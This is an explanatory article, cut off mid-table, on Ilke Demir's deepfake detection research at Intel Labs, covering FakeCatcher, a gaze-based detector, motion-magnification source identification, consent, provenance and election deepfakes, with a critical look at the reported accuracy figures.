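# Ilke Demir's deepfake research at Intel Labs beyond FakeCatcher

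## The Intel Labs program and Demir's public statements on generative AI and elections

Ilke Demir is a computer scientist who led the Trusted Media team at Intel Labs, the research arm of the chipmaker Intel. The team worked on telling real video from fake, generating synthetic people responsibly, and recording where media comes from. Its best-known product is FakeCatcher, a detector that looks for signs of a pulse in a face on video. Demir did most of this work with Umur Aybars Çiftçi of Binghamton University, whose name appears as Ciftci in the papers. The work also includes a detector that examines eyes and gaze, a method that magnifies tiny facial motions to identify the program that made a fake, and My Art My Choice, which alters images so that generative models cannot use them well.

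### Deepfakes and two ways to catch them

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording of a person that a neural network has made or altered. Demir defined the term a little more widely in an interview for TechChannel's *A Deep Dive Into Deep Fakes With Dr. Ilke Demir*, counting any media in which "the actor or the action of the actor is not real".

The program that produces a deepfake is called its generator, and generators can work quite differently. A common face-swapping tool trains two autoencoders, networks that use an encoder to compress an image into a short code and a decoder to rebuild it. The two share an encoder, but each person's face has its own decoder. Passing one person's face through the shared encoder and then the other person's decoder produces the second person's face with the first person's pose and expression.

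A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that dates from 2014, consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates faces, and the other classifies each face as real or fake. Both improve during training until the generated faces look convincing. Diffusion models came later and now power many popular image generators. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and teaching the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise alone and removes a little at each step, often guided by a text prompt or an input image.

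The obvious way to detect deepfakes is to train a network on many real and fake videos and let it find whatever separates the two. Demir calls this approach blind, because nobody tells the network what to look for. It can be very accurate on familiar material. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) lists several earlier detectors with accuracies between 95% and 99%, but most of those handled the output of a single generator. Blind detectors tend to learn the quirks of the fakes in their training set, and a new generator has different quirks. In a podcast that Intel published around October 2022 (the page is undated, but the conversation touches on that month's news), Demir added that such detectors are also easy to fool deliberately.

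Her alternative, a human-signal detector, checks for something that living people show on camera and that generators fail to reproduce, such as a pulse or a coordinated gaze. The advantage of this approach is that the signal does not depend on which program made the fake. However, a future generator could in principle learn the signal too, and Demir describes generation and detection as an arms race.

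FakeCatcher was the first detector that she and Çiftçi built on this idea. When the heart pumps blood into the face, the skin changes colour very slightly. People cannot see the change, but software can measure it using a technique called photoplethysmography, or PPG. Çiftçi and colleagues take six PPG signals from each short segment of video, two each from the left cheek, the right cheek and the middle of the face. One of the two uses the green colour channel, which survives video compression well, and the other uses a colour measure that is less affected by changing light. In a real video, the signals are consistent across the face and over time, as expected when a single heart drives them all. In fakes, they are less consistent. The system arranges each segment's signals into a map, scores the map with a neural network, and combines the segment scores to classify the video as real or fake.

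Intel launched a commercial version in November 2022 and advertised 96% accuracy without naming the test. Demir said in the TechChannel interview that the figure came from FaceForensics, an older collection whose fakes all come from one program. Accuracy is lower on more varied material. The paper reports 94.65% on FaceForensics++, 91.50% on a set of celebrity face swaps called Celeb-DF, and 91.07% on just over 140 videos that the researchers gathered from the internet, with unknown generators and varied compression. The last figure is the best guide to how the detector would perform on the videos a news desk or social media platform would meet. It is still respectable, since networks trained blindly on the same material reached about 54%, according to Demir, which is barely better than chance.

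Demir and Çiftçi report results on the FaceForensics++ dataset in more than one paper. To build it, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) took 1,000 real videos from YouTube and ran forgery programs over them automatically. One program, DeepFakes, is the autoencoder face swap described above. FaceSwap also replaces one face with another, while Face2Face keeps the person's identity but transfers somebody else's expressions onto the face. A fourth program, Neural Textures, was added later. FaceSwap and Face2Face are computer graphics methods that fit a 3D model to the face, so a good part of this standard deepfake test consists of videos that are not, strictly speaking, deepfakes, and none of its videos were made with diffusion models.

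The videos are also easier for a detector to classify than much of what circulates online. The forgery programs failed on faces turned far to the side or partly covered, so the researchers removed such clips by hand. They did compress the videos to imitate what social networks do, and heavy compression made it harder for people to tell real images from fake ones. In a study, 143 participants, mostly computer science students, each looked at 60 still images for a few seconds apiece, half of them fake. They judged 72% correctly when the images came from uncompressed video and 61% when compression was heavy.

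### From Intel to Cauth AI

Demir studied computer engineering at Middle East Technical University and took a doctorate at Purdue, according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review. Before the deepfake work she had been a postdoctoral researcher at Facebook, where she worked on generating street addresses for places that lack them, and had contributed to films at Pixar. At Intel she first did research for Intel Studios, a stage for filming people in 3D. The main dates after that are these:

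- **November 2019:** a two-day workshop on "deep fakery" takes place at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles. Demir is one of thirteen authors of the white paper that follows in January 2020.
- **July 2020:** the FakeCatcher paper, in circulation since 2019, appears in a leading computer vision journal, according to the references in Intel's *Certified Human*, a promotional video.
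- **September 2020:** Çiftçi, Demir and Lijun Yin, also of Binghamton, publish a method that uses pulse signals for source detection, which means working out which generator made a fake.
- **May 2021:** Demir and Çiftçi publish the gaze detector.
- **November 2022:** Intel launches its real-time detection platform, which can check up to 72 video streams at once on a single server processor.
- **August 2023:** Computer Vision News (2023) interviews Demir, who is still leading the Trusted Media team.

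Demir has since left Intel Labs, according to an undated biography for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's keynote talk *Can You Still Trust the Eye in the Sky?*. The biography describes her as founder and chief executive of Cauth AI, a company "building responsible AI platforms for the future of content". There seems to be no public record of when she left or what became of the Trusted Media team.

The same biography credits Demir with having "single-handedly" built the Trusted Media research stream. That may be fair if it means setting up the program inside Intel, but she did not invent the detectors alone. Çiftçi is first author on FakeCatcher, and Intel amended its launch announcement on 15 November 2022 to describe the collaboration better. Demir herself told TechChannel that she had the idea that human videos must contain some dependable mark of authenticity and thought of PPG, then brought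 in Çiftçi because he was the expert on PPG signals. Together they studied how the signals behave in real and fake videos.

### What Demir asks of generative AI

Demir has never argued against synthetic media as such, and the IPAM white paper already distinguished uses by purpose. In *White paper: Deep fakery – an action plan*, Chu, Demir and colleagues (2020) accept that the technology has artistic, scientific and therapeutic uses, and keep the term "deep fakery" for malicious or antisocial ones. They do not expect to eliminate malicious uses. The summary on the institute's website, IPAM's *White Paper* (2020), compares the problem to crime and sets the goals of reducing the harm to a manageable level and giving redress to people who are still hurt. Demir and her co-authors treat this as a job for lawyers, social scientists and cryptographers as much as for machine learning researchers.

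By 2023 Demir was putting more weight on how engineers build generative models. "If we start with a responsible generative model, then everything else will follow," she told Computer Vision News that August. She said the responsibility would have to go into the network's architecture, its training objective, the training data, and watermarks in the output. This ambitious claim can hold only for models that responsible people build. A well-designed model at Intel doesn't stop people from misusing other models' code. Demir told TechChannel that researchers routinely share their code and that Çiftçi had seen high school students download it to make deepfakes.

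Demir raises consent more often than any other condition. In her standard example, from Intel Studios, the host of an augmented reality series could not travel to the 3D stage during the Covid pandemic, so he filmed himself at home. With his knowledge and agreement, the team transferred his performance onto a 3D capture they already had of him. In the Intel podcast, she contrasted this with the many Tom Cruise deepfakes online and wondered whether Cruise receives any of the money they earn. She would like the law to recognise something like deepfake rights, so that such agreements are no longer improvised.

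Demir and her colleagues designed My Face My Choice, a proposal for social networks, for people who appear in photos without their consent. Anyone in a photo could decide who sees their face, and all other viewers would see a synthetic face instead. In Egyptian Gazette's *Intel's Ilke Demir sheds light on fight against deepfakes with FakeCatcher* (2023), Demir says that the system converts each face into a point in a mathematical space where similar faces lie close together. It then picks a synthetic face of similar age and gender from among the most distant points and blends it into the photo. Demir says that neural networks can sometimes undo blurring, a simpler method, and that people dislike looking at photos full of blurred heads. No platform had adopted the idea when she spoke to TechChannel around the start of 2023.

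My Face My Choice also illustrates what Demir means by a beneficial deepfake, which very often hides someone's identity. Her favourite example is a documentary about persecuted LGBTQ people in which synthetic faces conceal the speakers' identities while keeping their expressions. She has also described video therapy in which the therapist sees the patient's expressions on another face, and cars that replace the faces of passers-by before sending street footage to a server. She considers impersonation the worst thing deepfakes do, and the Egyptian Gazette interview describes a technical way to avoid it, which is to build each synthetic face from regions of several source images so that the result matches no one. Demir calls such a face "completely new and innocent". The method avoids copying one individual, but it leaves open whether the people in the source images agreed to their use, unless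 those images are themselves synthetic, as they are in My Face My Choice.

Demir relies on provenance to let viewers check consent. A provenance record is attached to a file and shows who made it, how, for what purpose and with whose permission, along with every later edit. Intel belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes technical standards for such records and also includes Adobe, Arm, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic. In the podcast, Demir described the stages at which a record could be added. A camera could sign every photo at capture, but she did not expect this soon because every camera manufacturer in the world would have to agree. A generator could build a signature into the images it creates, and editing software could sign whatever passes through it. By the time someone watches a video, only detection is possible, perhaps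 with a guess at the generator. She wanted the mark embedded in the media itself so that no central authority would have to vouch for each file.

Forgers have no reason to take part in a provenance scheme. Intel acknowledges in an article on the Trusted Media program that not all media passes through certification. Until most authentic media does, a missing provenance record is only weak evidence of forgery. Demir wants both detection, as the short-term answer, and provenance, as the long-term one.

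She also wants more than one kind of detection. In the Computer Vision News interview, she listed detectors for pulse, gaze, natural motion, and the match between head movements and voice. It is hard to say how far Intel ever combined them. An early summary, SoS-VO's *Detection Stays One Step Ahead of Deepfakes—for Now*, described a platform that would launch with FakeCatcher and eventually add other methods. Another launch report, AI Business' *Intel Labs*, describes gaze analysis as part of the product from the start, while Intel's own announcement describes only blood flow. None of these accounts gives an accuracy for the detectors working together. Demir makes her clearest case for combining methods in the Oak Ridge abstract, where she recommends using both forensic detection and protection embedded in the image for satellite images.

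Another requirement is review by people outside the engineering team. Demir told ZDNET that lawyers, social scientists and psychologists examined Intel's systems for bias and for ways a technology could hurt people (*Real-time deepfake detection*, undated, apparently mid-2023).

### Elections

Demir seems to have said very little in public about elections. The only direct remark that is easy to find is a sentence in the Intel podcast, where she says that the problem is only beginning, "especially for elections, especially for defaming purposes". Press articles about her work often mention political misinformation, but usually in the journalist's words rather than hers.

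She made the remark while discussing a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. She criticized the platform that carried the video for acting only after users had reported it. People in a war zone, she said, do not watch the news critically. A detector that checked videos on upload could have immediately attached a warning with a confidence level, such as 80%. She also worries that, over time, people who know that anything might be fake will stop believing true recordings, and that anyone caught on a genuine video can dismiss it as a deepfake. She traces this concern to the social scientists at the 2019 workshop.

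Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is a good test of both worries, because newspapers at the time asked whether it was the first election swung by deepfakes. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard it. The clip came out during a legally required silence period, when the media could not discuss election developments, and Šimečka lost despite leading in the polls.

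In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an analysis in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) find the popular reading of these events "reductive". The polls had probably understated support for the winner, Robert Fico, because his distrustful voters avoided pollsters. Pro-Kremlin websites had operated in Slovakia since at least 2010. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation. De Nadal and Jančárik do not dismiss the clip, however, because prominent politicians shared it and it spread through Telegram channels, where its reach is difficult to measure.

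The Slovak case only partly supports Demir's position. A collapse of trust clearly matters, as she says, but in Slovakia it came before the deepfake and made people ready to believe it. Her proposed remedy would have done little, because FakeCatcher needs a face on video and this deepfake was a voice recording. It also spread partly by chain email, where there is no platform to run a check.

A wider count also suggests a smaller problem than many people feared. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a May 2025 finding by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, of 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation across all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, or about four per country. The count doesn't measure how many people saw each case or how it affected them, and it stops at 2024. *Generative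 Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, which both voted in 2024, found that political uses of generative AI went well beyond the deceptions that journalists and fact-checkers were expecting. Some of the content promoted a candidate, and some was openly artificial, in which case a detector that labels it fake adds nothing.

The best-known outside trial of Intel's detector also used videos of politicians. In July 2023 the BBC ran a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden through it for *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*. The fakes, made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were mostly real videos with altered mouths and voices, and the system caught all but one. It did worse on the genuine clips, calling several of them fake. Pixelated footage makes blood flow harder to read, and the system ignored the sound, though some of the clips sounded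 obviously real. Demir replied that "verifying something as fake" and warning that "this may be fake" are "weighted differently", meaning that the tool errs on the side of caution. Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, did not dispute Intel's statistics but doubted that they were relevant to real-world conditions and wanted independent tests.

A dozen clips are too few to establish a detector's false alarm rate, the share of real videos it calls fake. That error matters most if platforms screen every upload, as Demir proposed. Suppose that one video in a thousand is fake and that the detector is right 91% of the time on both real and fake videos, roughly its score on internet footage. Out of a million uploads, it would catch 910 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag about 90,000 real videos, so only about one warning in a hundred would be correct. A cautiously worded label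 would reduce the harm from each false alarm. During a campaign, however, it would still help politicians dismiss embarrassing but authentic videos as fake, as Demir warned they might, because they could cite the detector's result.

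## Detecting deepfakes from eyes and gaze

When people look at something nearby, their eyes turn inwards until both point at it. Demir told the BBC that a person looking at you seems to shoot rays from their eyes to you, while a deepfake's eyes are "like googly eyes, they are divergent". *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?* (Demir and Çiftçi, 2021) presents a detector based on this difference. Earlier researchers had tracked blinks or compared the reflections on the two corneas, whereas Demir and Çiftçi combined dozens of measurements of the eyes and gaze direction. They also wanted a signal that did not depend on visible skin, because heavy make-up and poor lighting interfere with the colour changes that FakeCatcher measures.

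### From two rays to a verdict

In each frame, face-tracking software finds the eyes, and a gaze estimator supplies the outline of each iris and pupil and the direction in which each eye points. The system then casts a ray from each pupil in that direction. Points on the left ray are p + s·g, where p is the centre of the pupil, g is the gaze direction and s is the distance along the ray. Points on the right ray are likewise q + t·h. Two lines in three dimensions rarely meet, so a least-squares routine finds the values of s and t that bring the rays closest together. The midpoint between the two closest points is the estimated gaze point, and the distance between them is the gap. In a real video, the gaze point should lie in front of the face and the gap should be close to zero.

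This would be a decisive test if software could measure gaze exactly. For someone whose pupils are 63 mm apart, the lines of sight meet at an angle of about 6 degrees when they look at a screen 60 cm away, and under 2 degrees at two metres. Wilson, Shic and Jain (2023), in *Introducing Explicit Gaze Constraints to Face Swapping*, put the error of current gaze estimators at around 4 degrees. An error of that size in one eye could triple the apparent distance to the screen, or make a real person's eyes seem to diverge when they look at something two metres away. Demir and Çiftçi write that they care less about the exact values in a frame than about their consistency, which is sensible when the measurements are this noisy.

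They sort the measurements into five overlapping families. The visual features are the colours of the irises and pupils, the colour differences between left and right, and the areas of the eyes, irises and pupils. The geometric features include the gaze directions, the gaze point, the gap, the distances between the eyes and between the pupils, and the left-right differences in area. The temporal features track all these quantities over consecutive frames. In one fake, the difference in area between the two irises varied by 30 square millimetres, when a human iris covers only a little over 100. The metric features use cross-correlation to measure how closely the left and right eyes match. The spectral features record how strongly each signal varies at each frequency. Real eyes change little, so their signals occupy a few frequency bands, while the signals from fakes spread over many.

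The system packs these numbers into a block that Demir and Çiftçi call a signature. It has 40 rows, 20 for the signals over time and 20 for their spectra. Each row covers 32 frames, about a second of video, and each entry has three channels, enough to hold a colour or a position in space. This 40 × 32 × 3 block goes into a small network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a final layer of two. Training takes less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. The paper's appendix lists a 64-frame input, but 32 frames worked best in the experiments. Accuracy on FaceSwap videos was 91.62% with 32 frames and 86.93% with 64.

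The network scores each segment separately, and the system combines the scores into one verdict by averaging log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a segment is fake. A segment at 50% contributes nothing, one at 60% about 0.4, and one at 99% about 4.6. If five segments score 40% and a sixth scores 99%, a majority vote would classify the video as real, and so would a plain average, at 49.8%. The log-odds average is positive, so the system classifies the video as fake. A few clear seconds can therefore outweigh many doubtful ones, which helps when the face is often turned away or partly hidden. On FaceForensics++, accuracy is 83.12% per segment and 92.48% per video.

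### Accuracy within and across collections

Demir and Çiftçi trained and tested the detector on each of four collections separately, then ran two tests in which they trained it on one collection and used it to classify another.

| Training videos | Test videos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | FaceForensics++ | 92.48% |
| Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | 88.35% |
| DeeperForensics | DeeperForensics | 99.27% |
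| Fakes collected online | Fakes collected online | 80.00% |
| Celeb-DF | DeeperForensics | 80.72% |
| DeeperForensics | Celeb-DF | 73.68% |

The near-perfect result on DeeperForensics comes from easy material. The collection's real videos show 100 people under controlled conditions, and the researchers used only frontal views with uniform lighting and fakes without added distortion. Celeb-DF is harder, and its standard test set has 340 fakes and 178 real videos, so a detector that labeled every video fake would be 65.6% accurate.

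The last two rows matter most for the theory behind the detector, because a human signal should not depend on the generator. Accuracy fell by 15 to 19 points when the training and test videos came from different collections. If the final test used the standard Celeb-DF set, as the paper implies, 73.68% is only eight points better than labeling every video fake. The network evidently learned a good deal about the errors particular generators make in the eyes, or about how particular collections were filmed, along with whatever it learned about real gaze.

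The online fakes come from the internet collection that Demir and Çiftçi had already used to test FakeCatcher. They don't give the number of test videos, but several of their scores (80%, 75.55%, 73.33% and 68.88%) fit a test set of 45 or 90 videos. With 90 videos, the statistical uncertainty around 80% runs from about 71% to 87%, and with 45 it is wider. An ensemble of ordinary networks that saw the whole frame also scored 80%. This is hard to reconcile with Demir's later remark that blindly trained networks reached only about 54% on this material, although two simpler networks scored just under 49%.

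### The headline figure

The 92.48% accuracy for FaceForensics++ conflicts with the breakdown by generator in *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?*. Accuracy was 93.28% on DeepFakes and 91.62% on FaceSwap, the two face-swapping programs, but 59.69% on Face2Face and 57.02% on Neural Textures. Demir and Çiftçi expected the low scores because those two programs do not modify the eyes. Accuracy averaged 75.4% across the four generators and was 91.30% on real videos, so a test with half real videos and half fakes, split equally among the generators, would give about 83%. Even with perfect scores on the real videos and both face swaps, accuracy on that test would be only 89.6%.

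These results cannot all come from a single model on a single test set. Overall segment accuracy is 83.12%, but the highest accuracy for any one category is 81.02%, and an average cannot exceed its largest component.

Demir and Çiftçi don't explain the gap. Part of the reason is probably that they trained a separate model for each generator, since the segment-length experiment, which used only FaceSwap videos, gives exactly the same two figures as the FaceSwap line in the breakdown. But a model trained on all four generators would still have to classify fakes with untouched eyes. The choice of fakes may also matter. Demir and Çiftçi describe a pool of 1,000 real and 1,000 fake videos, but FaceForensics++ contains 4,000 fakes, and they don't say how they picked the 1,000. If most came from the face-swapping programs, 92.48% would be plausible, but it would be a figure for face swaps. Repeated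 runs on different random splits averaged 90.6% and 90.3%. A safer summary is that the detector is right about 90% of the time on face swaps and does little better than chance when a generator leaves the eyes alone.

This weakness affects a common type of political fake. The BBC reported that the system it tried also analysed eye movement, but most of those fakes showed the politicians' own eyes, so analysing gaze could not have helped much to catch them.

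### Which measurements do the work

Demir and Çiftçi also retrained the detector on FaceForensics++ with some of the features removed.

| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 92.48% |
| Geometric only | 91.82% |
| Visual only | 88.46% |
| Metric only | 87.79% |
| Temporal only | 85.28% |
| Spectral only | 84.46% |
| All except metric | 88.96% |
| All except geometric | 87.98% |
| "Raw gaze" only | 81.04% |
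| Gaze vectors only | 80.80% |

The geometric features alone do almost as well as the full set. They include the gap between the rays, but also the distance between the eyes and the differences in their size, and no condition clearly isolates the gap. Gaze directions alone give about 81%. The detector probably catches many fakes because the eyes change size or shift on the face, whatever they are looking at, so "googly eyes" describes only part of the mechanism.

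FakeCatcher scored higher than the gaze detector in all three of the paper's comparisons: 94.87% against 93.28% on DeepFakes, 95.75% against 91.62% on FaceSwap, and 91.07% against 80% on the online fakes. Demir and Çiftçi still argue for combining the two because, they say, their failures are "mutually exclusive". They support this with two examples. FakeCatcher accepted a fake that the gaze detector caught with 84.93% confidence, and it rejected a real video of someone in heavy make-up that the gaze detector accepted. They do not report how many errors the detectors shared or how a combined detector performed. Even if the two never failed on the same video, their error rates imply that they would disagree on about 29% of the online set, and a combined system would have to determine which result to use.

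The evidence for the gaze detector is stronger on blurred video. Demir and Çiftçi stress that it lost only 0.37 points under a 9×9 Gaussian blur, which smooths each pixel over a nine-pixel square, while FakeCatcher lost 20.66. Their table shows larger losses for the gaze detector under milder blurs, 6.6 points at 7×7 and 3.35 at 3×3. A weaker blur should not do more damage, so several points of these differences are probably chance variation between runs, and the 9×9 loss looks low by chance. Still, the largest of the three losses is about a third of FakeCatcher's at 9×9.

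### Whether the cue has lasted

The record of blink detection suggests that gaze detection could also become less effective as generators improve. In the 2021 comparisons, a blink detector scored between 54% and 67%, and Demir and Çiftçi concluded that generators had learned to fake blinks. They expected the arms race between generators and detectors to continue, and wrote that their findings could help people make deepfakes with consistent gaze, which would be useful for avatars and virtual reality.

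Two years later, Wilson and colleagues cited their detector and showed how to train face-swapping models to keep the gaze correct. Ordinary training compares the whole face with the original, and the eyes occupy only about 5.6% of it, so mistakes there add little to the total error. Wilson and colleagues ran a gaze estimator on the original and reconstructed faces, measured the angle between the two gaze directions, and multiplied the image error around the eyes by that angle. In DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, this cut the average gaze error from 5.98 to 4.71 degrees across 12 pairs of faces. DeepFaceLab's existing option to give extra weight to the eyes and mouth reduced the error nearly as much, to 4.85 degrees.

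Correcting the gaze in face swaps did not make them harder for people to spot. In *Towards mitigating uncann(eye)ness in face swaps via gaze-centric loss terms* (Wilson, Shic and colleagues, 2024), 109 participants watched videos and judged 70.67% of the face swaps to be fake, both with and without the correction. The researchers suggest that fakes with better gaze will make good training data for gaze-based detectors. That holds only while the fakes still contain gaze errors for a detector to learn. The correction uses a single gaze direction for the whole face, so it does not directly force the two eyes to converge.

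Demir and Çiftçi argued in 2021 that generators lacked detailed eye models, but the system in *Roll Your Eyes* (2025) has explicit three-dimensional eyeballs. It takes a separate gaze direction for each eye, so a user could aim both eyes at the same point. The system redirects gaze and does not swap faces, but a forger could in principle combine it with a face-swapping tool.

Face-swap developers now measure gaze routinely. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that swaps faces at about 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. It scores 0.881 for gaze preservation, where 1 means the direction is identical to the original. A constant error of 28 degrees would produce the same score, though much of the shortfall may be measurement noise, since a version that transferred far less of the new identity scored only 0.883. This metric,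 too, measures direction and not convergence. Neither Luo and colleagues nor the two Wilson papers report running the 2021 detector on their fakes, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

In *GazeForensics*, He, Peng and colleagues (2023) argued that detectors built only on biometric features discard other useful clues. They trained a general detector with an added penalty that pulls part of its internal representation towards that of a gaze estimator, and left the rest free to learn anything. They report better results than earlier methods on the public datasets FaceForensics++ and WildDeepfake. However, the unconstrained part can learn a particular generator's quirks, as any blind detector does.

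*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes a system that estimates where on the screen a caller is looking. Video-call software has access to what each person sees, so it can extend the caller's estimated gaze to the plane of the screen and compare the point it hits with six landmarks on the other person's face. Speakers tend to look away from the face more than listeners do, so the system also takes into account who is talking. A network classifies about a minute of the call at a time.

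The researchers recorded conversations with 47 volunteers and made two deepfake versions of each with real-time or nearly real-time programs. Detection accuracy averaged 82%, ranging from 72% to 88% across ten divisions of the data. Because two thirds of the recordings were fake, always answering "fake" would score about 67% if the test data kept those proportions. In separate tests, accuracy was 99% on FaceShifter, which works from a single photograph, but 73% on DeepFaceLive, the more convincing program.

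DeepFaceLive made the distance between the gaze point and the other person's nose more variable than in real calls, while FaceShifter made it less variable. Earlier gaze studies that Kohler and colleagues review also disagree, with one finding that deepfake eyes are unusually still and another that their gaze is unusually scattered. This fits the drop in Demir and Çiftçi's cross-dataset tests, because a network that has learned one kind of error may miss the other. Kohler and colleagues also abandoned a gaze estimator that needed calibration for each user, because calibrating it removed the difference between real and fake gaze. Some of the signal may therefore be a steady offset that a generator's developers could correct.

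Their system uses one gaze direction per face, so it does not test whether the eyes converge. Glare on glasses caused large errors in its estimates. The researchers also warn that it could mistake people with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, for deepfakes, because they could not ensure that such people were properly represented in the sample. The risk is presumably greater for Demir and Çiftçi's detector, which treats misaligned eyes as evidence of forgery.

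## Identifying a deepfake's generator by magnifying facial motion

FakeCatcher and the gaze detector only classify a video as real or fake. Source detection also identifies the program that made the fake, which could help investigators track how people misuse a particular generator. *FAME* (2025), which presents a later system for identifying the program behind a face swap, still calls the task "critical yet underexplored".

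Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2020) believe that *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?* was the first attempt to identify the generator behind a deepfake video. They assumed that each generator distorts the pulse signal in its own way. Their system divides the skin between the eyes and the mouth into 32 squares and reads a pulse signal from each over 64 frames, about two seconds. It stacks the signals and their frequency spectra into a small image, which an image-recognition network classifies as coming from a real video or a particular generator. On FaceForensics++, the system was 93.39% accurate.

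Two years later, Çiftçi and Demir (2022), in *How Do Deepfakes Move?*, looked for the same kind of signature in movement.

### How motion magnification works

Motion magnification exaggerates movements that are too small to see. If a point on the face moves by a distance d between two frames, the software redraws the second frame so that the point moves by (1 + a)d, where a is the chosen amplification. With a = 1, a cheek that shifts by a fifth of a pixel appears to shift by two fifths.

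One way to magnify facial motion uses phase. The software breaks each frame into wave-like patterns of different sizes and orientations. When a pattern of wavelength λ shifts by d, its phase changes by 2πd/λ. The software can magnify the shift to (1 + a)d by multiplying the phase change by 1 + a, without tracking individual points. The other way, which Çiftçi and Demir call deep magnification, uses a trained network to separate the shapes in a frame from the textures, exaggerate the change in shape between frames, and put the textures back. Deep magnification handles mixed movements better, while the phase method can isolate very small ones.

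Demir's team expected magnification to affect real and fake faces differently. In a real face, it should exaggerate muscle movements, which are coordinated across the face and over time. In a fake, the generator's noise is stronger than these tiny movements, so magnification should exaggerate the noise, which should differ between generators.

The system works in five steps:

1. It takes four samples of 16 consecutive frames, spread evenly through the video. Each lasts about half a second.
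2. It finds the face in every frame, aligns it, and scales it to 112 × 112 pixels.
3. It magnifies the motion in each sample both ways. Deep magnification produces three colour channels, and the phase method produces a fourth channel from a sliding window of five frames.
4. A 3D convolutional network, whose filters cover time as well as height and width, assigns each sample to the real class or to one of the generators.
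5. The four samples vote, and the majority decides the class of the video.

### The headline results

Çiftçi and Demir used 700 videos from each of six FaceForensics++ classes to train the system and 300 from each to test it. Five of the classes were fakes, made by the four generators described earlier and by FaceShifter, a GAN-based face-swapping program. The system's accuracy was 97.17% on FaceForensics++ and 94.03% on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of about 20,000 videos. FakeAVCeleb's fakes come from two face-swapping programs and from Wav2Lip, which changes the mouth to match a soundtrack. Wav2Lip was the hardest to identify, with an accuracy of 84.85%.

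The FakeAVCeleb test set seems to have been small. The conference version of *How Do Deepfakes Move?* (Demir and Çiftçi, 2024) lists 10,177 videos and reserves 30% for testing, or about 3,050, but the published percentages fit a test set of only 385 videos, of which 70 were real.

Çiftçi and Demir compare their 97.17% with 93.69% for the pulse method, but the two systems sorted videos into different classes. The pulse figure comes from an experiment in which Ciftci and colleagues added 1,000 Celeb-DF fakes as a sixth class and did not include FaceShifter. Motion is still clearly better at telling generators apart, scoring between 5 and 11 points higher on each of the four generators that both systems were tested on. The pulse method was better at recognising real videos, with 97.3% correct against 91% for motion.

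In the conference version, Demir and Çiftçi replaced the majority vote with an average of the four samples' scores, which raised accuracy to 97.77%, or 11 more correct videos out of 1,800. Combining the scores by log-odds, as the gaze detector does, gave only 90.61%, worse than the network's 95.92% on single samples, presumably because one confident mistake can outweigh three correct samples. Demir and Çiftçi describe no separate validation set, so they probably chose the voting rule and other settings based on results on the test videos. If so, the reported accuracy is somewhat inflated.

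### Whether the signal is motion

Using both kinds of magnification helped. Accuracy per sample was 91.54% with deep magnification alone, 85.61% with the phase method alone, and 95.92% with both. Increasing the deep magnification made the results worse:

| Deep magnification | Accuracy per sample |
|---|---|
| 2× | 91.54% |
| 3× | 86.86% |
| 4× | 83.16% |
| 10× | 74.90% |

Neither version of the paper reports a 1× result, for the same network on unmagnified video, so the results don't show how much magnification contributes, or whether it contributes anything. Demir and Çiftçi say that too much magnification destroys the generator's traces. Magnification also adds errors. *Infused Suppression Of Magnification Artefacts For Micro-AU Detection* (2025), on recognising tiny facial movements, shows faces that the process has visibly deformed, and *MEGMAG* (2026) notes that one classical family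 of methods adds noise at high settings.

Other details suggest that muscle movement matters less than the theory implies. When Demir and Çiftçi cut the samples to four frames, about an eighth of a second, the system still classified 94.95% of videos correctly, though a face hardly moves in that time. They also kept the frequency settings from the original paper on phase-based magnification, which appear to be for a camera shooting 600 frames a second. On ordinary video at 30 frames a second, those settings would pick out movements that repeat about four times a second, and the five-frame window is shorter than one such cycle. Demir and Çiftçi do not explain why these settings would suit facial muscles. The network may mostly be recognising the texture of each generator's noise, which is enough to identify the source but is not a biological signal.

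Çiftçi and Demir also tried other networks on the same magnified samples.

| Network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|
| C3D (the one they chose) | 99.66% | 95.92% |
| SqueezeNet | 99.19% | 62.65% |
| Simple3DViT | 93.11% | 53.56% |
| ShuffleNet | 98.85% | 48.16% |
| 3DViT | 98.60% | 45.97% |
| CNN-LSTM | 95.76% | 44.21% |

They attribute the poor test scores to overfitting, meaning that a network memorises its training videos and learns little that applies to new ones. They argue that magnified motion is so informative that deep and complex networks overfit easily. The networks certainly overfitted, but complexity does not explain it well, because SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are compact designs, while the chosen network has about 50 million weights in two of its layers alone.

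If magnification made each generator's signature obvious, more than one network design in six should have learned it, though the others may have been badly tuned. Most designs learned something else that separated the training videos, and they failed on new videos from the same collection. This makes the method look fragile, because videos from a different source are a harder test than any in the table.

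### Errors on real videos

The 97.17% is the mean of six class scores, so real videos account for only a sixth of it. The full results for FaceForensics++ are less even:

| True source | Correct | Called real | Assigned to a wrong generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FaceSwap | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FaceShifter | 99.67% | 0.33% | 0% |
| Face2Face | 99.33% | 0.67% | 0% |
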